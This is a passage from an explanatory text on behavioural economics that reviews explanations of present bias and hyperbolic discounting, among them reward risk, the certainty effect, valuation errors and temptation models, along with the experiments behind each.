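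Estimates from behaviour outside the laboratory also differ from one another. *Time-Inconsistency and Saving* compared the choices low-income tax filers made in advance about putting their refunds into an account they could not easily draw on with the choices they made on the spot. It estimated a β of 0.34 and a δ of 1.08 over eight months. Taken literally, that δ means that people value money more the later it comes, so the estimate probably reflects something else, such as a wish to build up savings. The β is also far below the 0.74 to 0.83 estimated for payday borrowers. People waiting for a refund may be short of cash on the day, which would lower the estimate.

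Meier and Sprenger found that some people's answers change from one year to the next, so even a laboratory measure of the right trait would predict individual behaviour imperfectly. If those changes are measurement error, the true link between present bias and everyday behaviour is stronger than it appears in the data.

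## The risk that later rewards never arrive

A promised payment can fail because a company goes bankrupt, an experimenter loses a list of names or the recipient moves away. Money paid now carries no such risk, so it is attractive for being certain as well as immediate. On any one day, someone with no present bias who thinks later payments have a one-in-five chance of never arriving makes the same choices as a person with a β of 0.8. Whether the first person would also break their plans depends on how they deal with risk.

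### An unknown chance of losing the reward

Suppose a promise is equally likely to fail at every moment. The chance that it still stands after t weeks is then e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. Someone who values a reward in proportion to its chance of arriving will discount it at a constant rate, so a known, constant risk produces no preference reversals.

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou pointed out that people rarely know the hazard rate. They have to average over the rates they think possible. Sozou's calculation, which Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains for general readers, assumes that low rates are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average rate is then k, and the average chance that the promise still stands after t weeks is

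∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to choices about delay. Each promise has a constant hazard rate, but the unreliable ones tend to fail early, so a promise that has lasted ten weeks is probably one of the safer ones.

With k at 0.2 a week, a person who cares only about the chance of being paid would value the payments as follows.

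| When the person chooses | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| Today | **$100 now: $100** | $110 in 1 week: $92 |
| Today | $100 in 10 weeks: $33 | **$110 in 11 weeks: $34** |
| Week 10, with both promises still standing | $100 now: $100 | **$110 in 1 week: $103** |

*Bold marks the choice in each row.*

The first two rows show a static reversal, but the person keeps to the plan in week ten. By then the promise has survived for ten weeks, so the average hazard rate has fallen from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 0.07. The person had already allowed for this on the first day, because a choice between weeks ten and eleven only matters if the promise lasts until week ten.

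The result does not depend on Sozou's curve. Saito (2015), in *A Relationship between Risk and Time Preferences*, proves that people keep their plans whenever three conditions hold: a reward today is certain, the chance of getting a later one falls steadily towards zero, and people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability, as expected utility theory requires. The person with the one-in-five worry would therefore keep to the plan. Saito knows of one exception, a 2005 model by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin in which rewards may also arrive early. Someone might plan to wait for a larger reward partly because it could come early, and give up when it hasn't. That person is responding to new information, so the change of plan is not a preference shift.

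An unknown hazard could therefore explain why some students in Halevy's classroom showed a static reversal and then did as they had planned, but so could other causes. *Weighted Temporal Utility* (Gerber and Rohde, 2013) shows that people who correctly expect their ordinary spending to change will also make non-stationary choices and stick to them.

This explanation requires people to have a lot of doubt. To prefer $100 now to $110 in a week, a person must have a k above 0.1, which means they see a more than 9% chance that the promise fails within the first week. With the k of 0.2 in the table, only one promise in three would still hold after ten weeks. That may be realistic for a loan to an unreliable friend, but it is hard to believe of the experiments in San Diego and Nairobi, where nearly all participants expected their money to arrive.

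Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's idea directly. They asked 31 students in Tokyo to choose between imaginary sums now and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years, and to say how sure they were that they would get the delayed money. The students' confidence fell along a hyperbolic curve, and those whose confidence fell fastest also discounted most steeply. But how sharply students marked down a reward for a given amount of doubt was not significantly related to how steeply they discounted delay. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that doubt goes along with discounting but doesn't explain it. With so few students and no real money, the missing correlation is only weak evidence for that conclusion, but the finding that confidence falls hyperbolically makes Sozou's assumption more credible.

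### Extra weight on certainty

Many people do not weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or a 96% chance of $110. The gamble is worth about $106 on average, but many people take the $100. If the choice is instead between a 77% chance of $100 and a 74% chance of $110, the ratio of the two probabilities is almost the same, yet many people now prefer the $110. Economists call this the certainty effect, and it is a version of a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

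Halevy connected the certainty effect to present bias in 2008. If a promise has a 1% chance of failing each week, $110 promised in four weeks has a 96% chance of being paid. The chance is 77% for $100 in 26 weeks and 74% for $110 in 30 weeks. Someone who shows the certainty effect would then take a certain $100 today over $110 in four weeks, but prefer the $110 when both payments are half a year further off.

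In the simplest version of Halevy's model, people reduce the value of anything uncertain to account for the risk, and then by a further fixed proportion. If the further reduction is 20% and the weekly risk is 1%, the weights on successive weeks are 1, 0.8 × 0.99, 0.8 × 0.99² and so on. These are the weights of the β–δ model with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.99, even though this person is not impatient. They therefore value every payment as the present-biased person at the start did.

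Unlike the person with an unknown hazard, this person breaks the plan. After four weeks the $100 has become certain and gets its full weight, while the $110 is still uncertain, so they take the $100. This assumes they judge the choice as a new one and ignore the risk they have already run. Someone who still saw the choice as part of the original gamble would have no reason to change the plan.

Halevy claimed that greater impatience about the present and the certainty effect always go together. In the comment *Strotz Meets Allais* (2011), Saito showed that one direction of this claim was false. Chakraborty and Halevy then found, in the reply and corrigendum *Strotz meets Allais* (2015), that people can be more impatient about the present without showing the certainty effect. If time is counted in whole weeks, choices over time involve only the probabilities associated with those weeks, so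 they reveal little about how a person treats other probabilities. The link returns if the pattern of impatience is the same for every unit of time. *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time* (Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito, 2019) gives the full conditions under which each pattern implies the other.

So if people see every future reward as risky, the certainty effect is enough to make them break their plans. Broken plans can have other causes, though, so it is less safe to infer the certainty effect from them. If the certainty effect is the cause, the person's ranking really does change as the $100 comes near, but because the $100 is now certain rather than because it is near.

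### Making both rewards uncertain

An experimenter can separate present bias from a preference for certainty by making an immediate reward uncertain. If β discounts everything that is not immediate, a 50% chance of $100 now should keep its advantage over a 50% chance of $110 in four weeks. If people prefer the immediate reward because it is certain, the advantage should disappear.

Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma ran this test in 1995 with six groups of people and imaginary payments in Dutch guilders.

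| Chance of payment, for both options | Chose 100 now over 110 in 4 weeks | Chose 100 in 26 weeks over 110 in 30 weeks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% | 45 points |
| 90% | 54% | 25% | 29 points |
| 50% | 39% | 33% | 6 points |

The 50% chance removed nearly all the present bias. Neither Sozou's account nor the β–δ model with ordinary expected utility can explain this, since both predict that halving both probabilities leaves each choice unchanged. Later experiments found the same pattern, but Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, notes that they too used imaginary money, or paid out on so few choices that the money was nearly imaginary. One paid out on three of 3,757 decisions.

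In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) used real money and offered no immediate payments. They had 80 students in San Diego divide budgets between a payment one week away and a second payment four or eight weeks after that. In some conditions, a payment had only a set chance of being sent, and the roll of a ten-sided die at the end of the session determined whether it was.

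If people follow expected utility theory, the way they divide a budget between a sooner and a later payment depends only on the ratio of the two payments' chances of arriving. They should make the same division when the sooner payment is certain and the later one has an 80% chance as when the chances are 50% and 40%. But students put about 15 percentage points more of their budget on the sooner payment when it was certain, and about 16 points more on the later payment when that was the certain one. When neither payment was certain, expected utility theory predicted their choices well.

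Because the certain payment was always at least a week away, present bias cannot explain its appeal. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that certainty, rather than temptation, may explain much of the present bias found in earlier experiments with money. This fits their other study, which found no present bias when later payments were reliable.

Critics soon offered another explanation, that students may have split their money between the two dates to reduce the risk of winning nothing. When the die determines each payment separately and each has a 50% chance, a student who puts everything on one date has a 50% chance of winning nothing, while one who splits the money has a 25% chance. Students put everything on one date in 81% of divisions when both payments were certain, but in only 26% when both had a 50% chance.

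In a comment on the original paper, Cheung (2015) repeated the experiment with two changes. When a single draw decided both payments, so splitting the money no longer reduced the risk, the difference between certain and risky choices fell by half. When participants chose from lists and so could not split the money, the difference disappeared. In another comment, Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015) show that a model in which people distort probabilities can explain the data if they care about the combined risk of the two payments. *Risk preferences may be time preferences* goes further and argues that the results are fully consistent with expected utility theory, because Andreoni and Sprenger treated money as spent when it was received.

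The wish to spread risk can explain why students divided their money more evenly when payments were risky. It may also explain part of the attraction of certain payments, since someone who puts everything on a certain payment has no risk to spread. The remaining evidence shows a modest attraction to certainty in one type of task. That doesn't establish that certainty causes present bias in general, but it does make experiments hard to interpret when they compare money today with a later payment that might not arrive.

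### Work that will certainly have to be done

Reddinger studied the same question using work instead of money. On a Monday in October 2019, 206 online workers in the United States and Canada divided 360 counting tasks between that Wednesday and the Wednesday after. On the first Wednesday, they divided the tasks again. Both times, they made choices at five exchange rates between work on the two dates. Of the 206 workers, 180 finished the experiment.

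The chance that a Wednesday decision would count varied by group. In the standard design, a computer picked one of the ten decisions at random, so each had a 10% chance. Some workers learned on Wednesday, before choosing, that one of that day's decisions would count, which raised each one's chance to 20%. Others knew from the start which exchange rate would apply, but not whether Monday's or Wednesday's choice would count. A fourth group knew both the rate and the day, so they knew they would have to carry out whatever they chose.

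| Chance that the Wednesday choice counts | β, main estimate | β, all groups pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 0.58 |

*Estimates from Reddinger.*

The gap between 0.90 and 0.28 is large. In the last two groups, each task done on the second Wednesday replaced 1.25 tasks on the first. At that rate, and with Reddinger's estimates of the other parameters, someone who planned 126 tasks for the first Wednesday would do about 105 on the day if their β were 0.90, and almost none if it were 0.28.

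The exact figure is very uncertain. Only about 30 people made Wednesday choices that were certain to count, and each made just one. The 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about 0.65. The main estimates also use the discount factor and cost curve from the 10% group, because the groups with a fixed exchange rate provide too little variation to estimate them. An earlier draft, Reddinger (2024), gave the pooled figures as the main result and found no present bias in the standard design. But both methods show a much stronger bias when the choice is certain to count, and the difference is statistically significant in both.

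The result does not closely match the certainty effect. In Keren and Roelofsma's study a 50% chance removed the bias, but here workers with a 50% chance were about as biased as those who were certain, with no statistically significant difference. β drops sharply between the 20% and 50% groups, but workers in the 50% group, unlike those in the 20% group, also knew the exchange rate. They may have responded to that knowledge rather than to the higher probability. Reddinger leaves this question to later research.

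Most modern experiments ask for many choices and put only one, picked at random, into effect. In the Berkeley experiment, any single division of work had at most an 18% chance of counting, and the estimated β was 0.89, almost the same as Reddinger's estimate for choices with a 10% chance. If people are more tempted by a choice that is certain to take effect, such experiments understate present bias in daily life, where someone who decides to leave the washing-up does leave it. Reddinger recommends that experimenters include at least one decision that is sure to count and has immediate consequences.

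Inattention could also explain these results. Someone who knows that a choice will probably be discarded may give it little thought and repeat roughly what they said on Monday, which would pull β towards 1 however they feel about certainty. Random payment would then also hide some present bias. But it does not hide that bias completely, since other experiments on work have used random payment and still found β between 0.70 and 0.83.

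### Reversals that risk does not explain

People who discount only because a promise might fail have no reason to restrict their future choices, and should want to stay flexible in case they learn more about the risk. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used this difference to study why people who say they value their privacy give away personal data for little in return. In an online experiment that put prices on both precommitment and flexibility, flexibility was more popular, and Cofone concludes that people are responding to uncertain risks rather than to temptation. This conclusion is too strong, because naive present-biased people would also see no need for commitment. But when people accept a costly restriction, as the Indian data-entry workers did, doubt about future payment cannot be the reason.

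Doubt about being paid also doesn't explain why those workers produced more on paydays. Explaining the increase would take a discount rate of 4% a day. If that rate reflected the risk of not being paid, workers would have a one-in-four chance of losing a week's wages, and they would not keep working for such a firm for 13 months.

The certainty effect is harder to rule out, because even slight doubt that a later reward will arrive is enough to produce it. It could explain the Nairobi experiment, in which a delay of a few hours removed most of the present bias. It could also make people want commitment, if they foresee how they will react once a reward is certain.

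Neither form of risk explains why present bias is so much weaker for money than for food and work. People can borrow and save to choose when they spend, but this doesn't protect them if an experimenter fails to pay. If risk were the main cause, choices about money should therefore show at least as much bias as choices about a snack a researcher brings them. We would expect the weaker bias for money if people give extra weight to immediate pleasure and discomfort.

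## Errors in valuing delayed rewards

People often don't know what a delayed reward is worth to them, though explanations based on risk, cash shortage or impatience assume they do. Few people could say offhand what sum today is exactly as good as $90 in three years, and even someone who discounts at a constant rate may misjudge it. These errors would cancel out over many people if they were as often too high as too low, but they don't, because people who are unsure tend to give answers near the middle of the range they are shown.

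### How a pull toward the middle mimics a hyperbolic curve

Suppose someone has no present bias and a monthly discount factor (δ) of 0.96, so each year of delay reduces a reward's value by 39%. A researcher shows them a list of sums from $0 to $100 and asks which sum today would be as good as $100 after a given wait. They are unsure, so each answer lies a fifth of the way from the correct sum to $50.

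| Wait for the $100 | Correct answer | Answer given | Value lost per year, judging by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96 | $87 | 82% |
| 1 year | $61 | $59 | 41% |
| 3 years | $23 | $28 | 34% |
| 7 years | $3 | $13 | 26% |

This person seems very impatient about short waits and fairly patient about long ones, like a hyperbolic discounter. Fitting the β–δ model to the one-month and one-year answers would give a β of about 0.90.

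The error depends on the length of the wait, not on when the wait begins. A person who values $100 in one month at $87 today will also say that $87 in six months is as good as $100 in seven, because both waits last one month. They show no static reversal and have no reason to drop a plan when the time comes to carry it out. A front-end delay, which moves both payments into the future, can therefore separate this error from present bias.

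### Sums that shrink without any wait

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave 500 people online a set of choices about delayed money and a matching set with no delay. In the delay task, people chose between, for example, $50 in 12 months and each of a list of smaller sums today. These choices were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years. In the matching task, the $50 was reduced by 4% twelve times in a row, and the remainder was payable at once. The correct value is about $31, and people who chose as if it were something else could lose real money.

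Time preference can't affect the matching task, yet people's choices followed the same pattern. They undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. As the number of shrinkings rose, the apparent yearly discount fell 86% as fast as it did with longer real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β–δ model to these choices, which involved no waiting, they estimated δ at 0.96, the true rate of shrinkage, and β at 0.85. For the real delays, β was 0.77. People who gave low values in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.34.

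Shrinking a sum 12 times is an arithmetic exercise, while people may judge a year's wait by how it feels. So the matching task shows that errors can produce the hyperbolic pattern, but not that they do so when people think about time. Two further experiments address this more directly.

### Doubt, inconsistency and harder sums

In one experiment, 645 people completed lists of choices between hypothetical sums of money, and 500 completed lists of choices between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for a week from a set date. After each list, people said how sure they were that the later reward was worth what their choices implied. They answered two of the lists twice. They expressed some doubt about 75% of the money decisions and 83% of the voucher decisions, and about 60% of the repeated answers differed from the first.

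The yearly discount rate for a one-month wait was about 4.5 times the rate for a seven-year wait when people had doubts about a money decision, but only twice as high when they had none. For decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the discount rate fell a tenth as steeply as the wait got longer as it did for the rest, so Enke and colleagues attribute at least 90% of the fall to errors.

That figure assumes that confident and doubtful people would otherwise discount alike, which may not be true. But doubt also predicted a steeper fall in comparisons of the same person's more and less confident answers, so differences between people can't fully explain the link. Doubt explained less of the estimated present bias. For money, β was 0.72 when people were doubtful and 0.87 when they were certain, and for vouchers it was 0.85 and 0.95. People can be certain and still wrong, so the remaining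 gap below 1 does not necessarily reflect a preference.

In the other experiment, Enke and colleagues made the problem harder by giving 302 people 25 seconds per list and writing either the dollar amounts or the dates as arithmetic, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12". Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and the share of inconsistent answers rose from 60% to 67%. The added difficulty made the yearly discount fall faster with delay, by 8.8 percentage points for each extra year compared with 6.9 in the ordinary version, but it lowered β only from 0.76 to 0.72.

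### Which estimates of present bias are contaminated

Enke and colleagues conclude that researchers should not infer β from how valuations fall as the wait gets longer, because errors produce much the same curve. They found no such problem with front-end delays. When they postponed both payments by four or six months, people discounted by 3 to 4 percentage points less per year in all three sets of real delays. Doubt did not predict the size of this effect. In the shrinking task the change went the other way, and in the harder version of the money task the effect disappeared. So errors don't seem to create present bias in this kind of comparison, though they may hide it.

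The present bias that remains is small. For someone who discounts money at 45% a year, a drop of four points corresponds to a β of 0.97 or 0.98, close to the average that Imai and colleagues found in convex time budgets. Andreoni and Sprenger's budgets also varied the sooner date while keeping the gap between the two dates fixed, so the error should have affected their estimate much less. The error may partly explain why studies that use lists report more present bias over money than studies that use budgets.

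### Asking for a wait instead of a sum

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, predicted that people's apparent discounting would depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose a sum to match a given wait or a wait to match a given sum. This shouldn't matter if people really discount hyperbolically. In the paper's model, people find it hard to trade money off against time, and the harder the comparison, the closer their answer is to the middle of the list of possible answers.

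Suppose the list now contains waits from zero to about three years, and people's answers shift toward the middle. Someone who would really wait 30 days for a slightly larger sum might say 100 and look more patient than they are. Someone who would really wait 900 days for a much larger sum might say 750 and look less patient than they are. The hyperbolic pattern should therefore reverse.

In an experiment with 302 people, those asked to state sums of money showed the usual steep discounting over short delays, while those asked to state delays were comparatively patient about short delays and impatient about long ones. A fixed discount curve, hyperbolic or otherwise, can't produce both results.

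The format also affected which option people seemed to prefer. Shubatt and Yang had 152 people compare payments such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. Most chose the sooner payment, but on average people gave the later one a higher value in today's money. When they valued both payments by stating a wait, the conflict between their choices and valuations disappeared.

Shubatt and Yang don't claim that errors explain all hyperbolic discounting. When people chose between two options, without a list, their choices still implied a discount rate that fell with delay, though less steeply than the rate implied by the stated sums.

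### Seeing the future dimly

Gabaix and Laibson locate the error in imagining the reward. Their perfectly patient person pictures a future pleasure and gets an impression that is right on average but noisy, with more noise the further away the pleasure is. Knowing this, the person sensibly moves the estimate toward what such pleasures are usually worth. If the usual value is μ and the true value is u, the average estimate at a delay of t is

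μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt)

when the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. Here α is the variance added per period, divided by the variance among rewards of that kind. If μ is zero, the estimate is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic curve with α in place of k.

In their example, which doesn't involve impatience, a driver can swerve now, at a cost of 2, or carry on and hit a pothole that will do damage of 4. Most potholes do damage of about 1, and this one is hard to make out from a distance. If the noise in what drivers see has nine times the variance of damage among potholes, they will on average expect damage of 1 + (4 − 1)/(1 + 9), or 1.3. That is less than the cost of swerving, so they carry on and hit it, though they would have swerved if they had seen it clearly.

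With α at one eighth a week, the person's average estimates of rewards worth 100 and 110 equal the hyperbolic discounter's values. The person therefore tends to prefer the larger reward when both are a month or more away, and the smaller one when it is available immediately. They abandon their plan to take the larger reward only because they can now judge the smaller one more accurately, so they do not want to commit in advance.

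Unlike a discount function, the model implies that patience should depend on experience and time to think. Gabaix and Laibson point to monkeys that discounted rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little in a similar task designed to resemble foraging. They also cite an experiment by Alex Imas, Michael Kuhn and Vera Mironova, in which people who had an hour to consider how to divide a job between the present and a later date chose more patiently than people who decided immediately. An extra hour shouldn't change anyone's β, but it could help people resist an impulse or picture the future, and the experiment doesn't establish which explains the added patience.

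### Similar dates, split waits and felt time

Older theories also attribute present bias to the way people compare delays. *"Economics and Psychology"?* (Rubinstein, 2003) proposed a three-step rule. If one option is both larger and sooner, people take it. If not, they check whether the two sums or the two dates look similar, and if only one pair does, they ignore it and decide by the other. Otherwise, they use some other method. Someone who thinks four and five weeks are much the same, but not today and next week, will plan to wait five weeks for $110 rather than take $100 in four, and then take the $100 when it comes due.

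Rubinstein looked for choices that hyperbolic discounting could not explain but this rule could. He gave each of 456 students one of two hypothetical choices. Of those offered $467 in June 2004 or $607.07 a year later, 55% chose to wait. Of those offered $467 on 16 June 2005 or $467.39 the next day, only 46% did. Under hyperbolic discounting, people are at least as impatient about earlier days as about later ones, so someone who refuses 39 cents for waiting that one day should also refuse 365 times as much, $142.35, for waiting the whole year before it. But most students offered $140.07 for the year accepted. In Rubinstein's view, $467.00 and $467.39 look so alike that people decide by the date.

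Different students answered the two questions, and the pattern would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so this experiment alone is not strong evidence. In another experiment, Rubinstein asked one group both whether they would take $997 on 1 November or $1,000 on 1 December, and whether they would bring forward four payments of $1,000, including the December one, by a month at a cost of $3 each. Among the 81 who answered both questions, 19 took the single payment early but left the four where they were, and only six did the reverse. The choices of the 19 don't fit the idea that impatience falls as rewards get further away, because anyone who pays $3 to hurry the December payment should then pay it for the nearer ones too. Rubinstein gives no measure of similarity, so the rule explains results more easily than it predicts them.

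Read (2001), in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, found that people discount more over a delay when it is split into parts, which he calls subadditive discounting. In his formula, a reward delayed by a time d keeps a fraction e^(−k·dˢ) of its value, with s below 1. If s is 0.7 and $100 in a year is worth $70 today, then a reward delayed by six months keeps about 80% of its value. A person who discounts the $100 in two six-month steps therefore values it at about $64 today, instead of $70.

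The usual evidence that discount rates fall with delay compares a short wait with a long one, both starting today. Subadditive discounting, in which people discount a period more when it is divided into parts, produces the same result even if each six-month stretch is discounted equally whenever it starts. All three of Read's experiments showed strong subadditivity, and none showed impatience falling as the interval moved away from the present. Read and Roelofsma (2003), in *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting*, found subadditivity again when people stated equivalent amounts instead of choosing between rewards.

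Subadditivity can lead people to choose in circles. Scholten and Read (2006), in *Discounting by Intervals*, describe an experiment in which the options were 7 guilders in one week, 8 in two weeks, 9 in four and 10 in seven. The most common pattern was to take the sooner sum in each neighbouring pair but to prefer the 10 guilders to the 7. People couldn't choose like this if they gave each option its own value. When Scholten and Read divided an interval into very short parts, however, people discounted less rather than more, so subadditivity doesn't hold at every scale.

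Enke and colleagues found subadditivity in their shrinking task too. It was at least as strong there as with real delays, and much weaker among people who were certain of their answers. Subadditivity therefore also seems to result largely from the difficulty of the problem.

A third idea is that people discount at a constant rate over time as they perceive it, but perceive long waits as shorter than they are. In *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009) asked people to mark the length of future periods on a line from "very short" to "very long". When they recalculated discount rates using these perceived lengths, the rates no longer fell with longer delays for most periods.

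Lines with fixed ends may compress long periods, so Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, let 66 students draw lines of any length to show how long delays felt. Felt time still grew only as calendar time to the power 0.72, so three years felt about six times as long as three months instead of 12 times. The students also said how much extra they would want for delaying a $75 gift certificate. Their yearly discount rate fell from 119% for a three-month wait to 41% for a three-year wait when calculated with calendar time, but only from 75% to 53% with felt time. Felt time thus accounts for about 70% of the fall, though the students reported the line lengths themselves and the sums were hypothetical.

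Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, show that ratings of duration can mislead when researchers compare separate groups. One group rated "3 h and 50 min" as longer than another group rated two and a half days. Bröder and Krauß instead had each person judge which of two waits was shorter. A wait described by its end date seemed 17% shorter than the same wait described in days in one experiment, and 7% shorter in another. This confirms that how long a wait feels varies with how it is described, but it doesn't test whether long waits feel compressed.

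### How far errors explain broken plans

All these accounts can explain why discount rates for money fall as the delay grows, but only some can also explain why people change their choices as a reward gets closer.

| Account | Static reversal | Broken plan | Reason to restrict later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers pulled toward the middle | No | No | No |
| Subadditive discounting (Read's formula) | No | No | No |
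| Similar dates | Yes | Yes | If foreseen |
| Felt duration | Yes | Yes | If foreseen |
| Noisy foresight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Present bias (β–δ model) | Yes | Yes | If foreseen |

*What each account predicts on its own, for the example of $100 or $110 a week later.*

A tendency to give middling answers can't explain why office workers in Amsterdam ordered fruit and then took chocolate, or why people choose fewer typing tasks for today than for next week. Enke and colleagues suspect that choices about consumption are as difficult as choices about money, and say new experiments are needed to test this. But participants in the work studies answered the same question about the present and about a later date, so an error that depends on the question's difficulty should affect both answers about equally.

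Felt duration explains present bias better. If felt time grows as calendar time to the power 0.72 over weeks too, a week that starts today feels about twice as long as one that starts in four weeks. But that curve puts only about a quarter of a week's discounting on the first day, whereas Augenblick found about two thirds for work. To match Augenblick's result, the power would have to be about 0.2, far from any value Kim and Zauberman measured.

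Noisy foresight also has trouble explaining a sudden drop in value just beyond the present if the noise grows steadily with delay. It could produce the drop if everything beyond the present were blurred by some minimum amount, which is plausible for an unfamiliar reward but much less so for typing. Augenblick and Rabin's participants had seven weeks to learn what the typing was like, and they still wanted to do less of it in the present than later. The model also can't explain why some Indian data-entry workers risked part of their wages to hold themselves to a target.

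Noisy foresight is a more plausible explanation for the snack choices. A week ahead, both the taste of chocolate and the benefits of fruit are hard to picture, but on the day only the benefits of fruit are still hard to picture. However, people who have eaten both hundreds of times should have a fair idea of how much they will enjoy the chocolate, unless hunger distorts their judgment, and the Amsterdam experiment balanced hunger between the advance and same-day choices.

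## Temptation and self-control

Someone who has eaten fruit and chocolate hundreds of times may know exactly what each is worth to them and still take the chocolate. In the β–δ model, this happens because their ranking changes, so that they prefer the fruit a week ahead and the chocolate on the day. Other economists think the ranking can stay the same, but refusing the chocolate takes effort that the person may not think worthwhile. Both accounts can explain broken plans and a wish for commitment, so the best way to tell them apart is to study people who resist as well as people who give in.

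### The value of a menu

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) imagine a person who picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. In the morning, the person is choosing between menus. Each dish x has a value u(x), which is how good it would be if it were the only dish, and a temptation value v(x), which is how strong an urge the person will feel to eat it. The value of a menu A is

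U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can be any dish on the menu. The person eats the dish with the highest u + v. If that is also the most tempting dish, the two v terms cancel and the menu is worth the dish's u. If it isn't, the person also loses the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one they eat. Gul and Pesendorfer call this loss the cost of self-control.

Suppose the menu offers salad, with a u of 10 and a v of 0, and cake, with a u of 6. If the cake's v is 3, then u + v is 10 for the salad and 9 for the cake. The person eats the salad, but the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 to them, because refusing the cake takes effort. If the cake's v is 8, its u + v is 14, so they eat it, and the menu is worth 14 − 8 = 6. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 10 in both cases, so the person would give up something to eat there.

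A present-biased person may not want this. Suppose the salad gives 10 units of benefit later, the cake gives 6 units of pleasure at once, and δ is 1. In the morning, the person prefers the salad. At lunchtime, if their β is 0.8, the salad counts for 8, so they eat it without regret. If their β is 0.5, it counts for 5, so they eat the cake.

| Person | Salad only | Cake only | Both | Eats from both |
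|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted by cake (v = 3) | 10 | 6 | 7 | Salad |
| Tempted by cake (v = 8) | 10 | 6 | 6 | Cake |
| Present-biased (β = 0.8) | 10 | 6 | 10 | Salad |
| Present-biased (β = 0.5) | 10 | 6 | 6 | Cake |

*Value of each menu in the morning. For the present-biased people, β reduces all the morning values equally, so the table leaves it out.*

Two people might choose cake from a menu of cake and salad for different reasons, one because she always gives in to temptation and the other because her preferences change, as in Strotz's model. Gul and Pesendorfer show that these two people value menus identically and make the same choices. Two people who choose the salad can value menus differently if only one of them is tempted by the cake, because only that person would pay to have it taken off the menu. Similarly, a former smoker who will never relapse may still welcome a ban on smoking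 in bars, because it spares him the effort of resisting.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime. When the cake's v is 8, refusing it gives the person 10 − 8 = 2 and eating it gives them 6, so they eat it. In the morning they wish the cake weren't going to be there, but they agree that if it is, they should eat it. The person with a β of 0.5, by contrast, wants in the morning to eat the salad even if the cake is there, and so objects to their own later choice.

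This consistency depends on how we describe the options. Gul and Pesendorfer treat salad eaten within reach of cake as a different outcome from salad eaten with no cake available. A researcher who records only the dish will see someone order salad in advance and take cake on the day, and will conclude that the person's ranking has changed. Even Strack and Taubinsky's pricing method would class this person as time-inconsistent, because the person would pay for the salad when choosing in advance and for the cake when choosing at lunchtime. Revision experiments therefore can't show whether people who give in have changed their preferences or are avoiding the effort of resisting temptation.

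The model also makes a questionable assumption, which Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness, that a combination of two menus can't be better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that this rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Someone on a diet may not know whether they will crave crisps or ice cream at lunchtime. A menu with salad and both treats could then be worse for them than one with salad and either treat alone, because the larger menu is more likely to include the treat they crave.

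### Planners and doers

The economist Thomas Schelling described smokers as sometimes acting like two people, one who wants healthy lungs and a long life and another who loves tobacco. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler 1978, published in 1981) turned this idea into a formal model. In the model, a person consists of a "doer" for each period, who cares only about spending in that period, and one "planner", who cares about spending in every period.

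Strotz had also described a person as a series of selves, but without a planner. Shefrin and Thaler objected that a change of taste does not by itself explain why people limit their own future choices. Someone who at three o'clock wants fish for dinner, but knows they will want meat by dinnertime, has no obvious reason to buy the fish. In their view, people limit their choices because they have conflicting desires at the same moment, such as wanting to eat the cake and wanting not to.

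*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes the conflict more precisely, as one between a patient long-run self and a short-run self. Both get the same pleasure from the present, but the short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self acts, at a cost to both. In the simplest version, this cost of self-control is λ times the immediate pleasure the person gives up, which makes this version a special case of Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

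In the lecture slides *Time Preferences*, Dean (2022) applies the model to saving. A person with logarithmic utility who can spend all their wealth at any time saves a share δ/(1 + (1 − δ)λ) of it in each period. With a yearly δ of 0.95, they spend 5% of their wealth each year if self-control causes no strain (λ = 0). If λ is 1, they spend about 9.5%, because spending more reduces the strain of holding back. Fudenberg and Levine note that this extra spending disappears if the money is in a bank and the person decides how much to withdraw before they have a chance to spend it, because the short-run self gets no immediate pleasure from a withdrawal and is easy to control. They predict that people will spend an unexpected sum more readily if they receive it in cash than if it arrives in their bank account.

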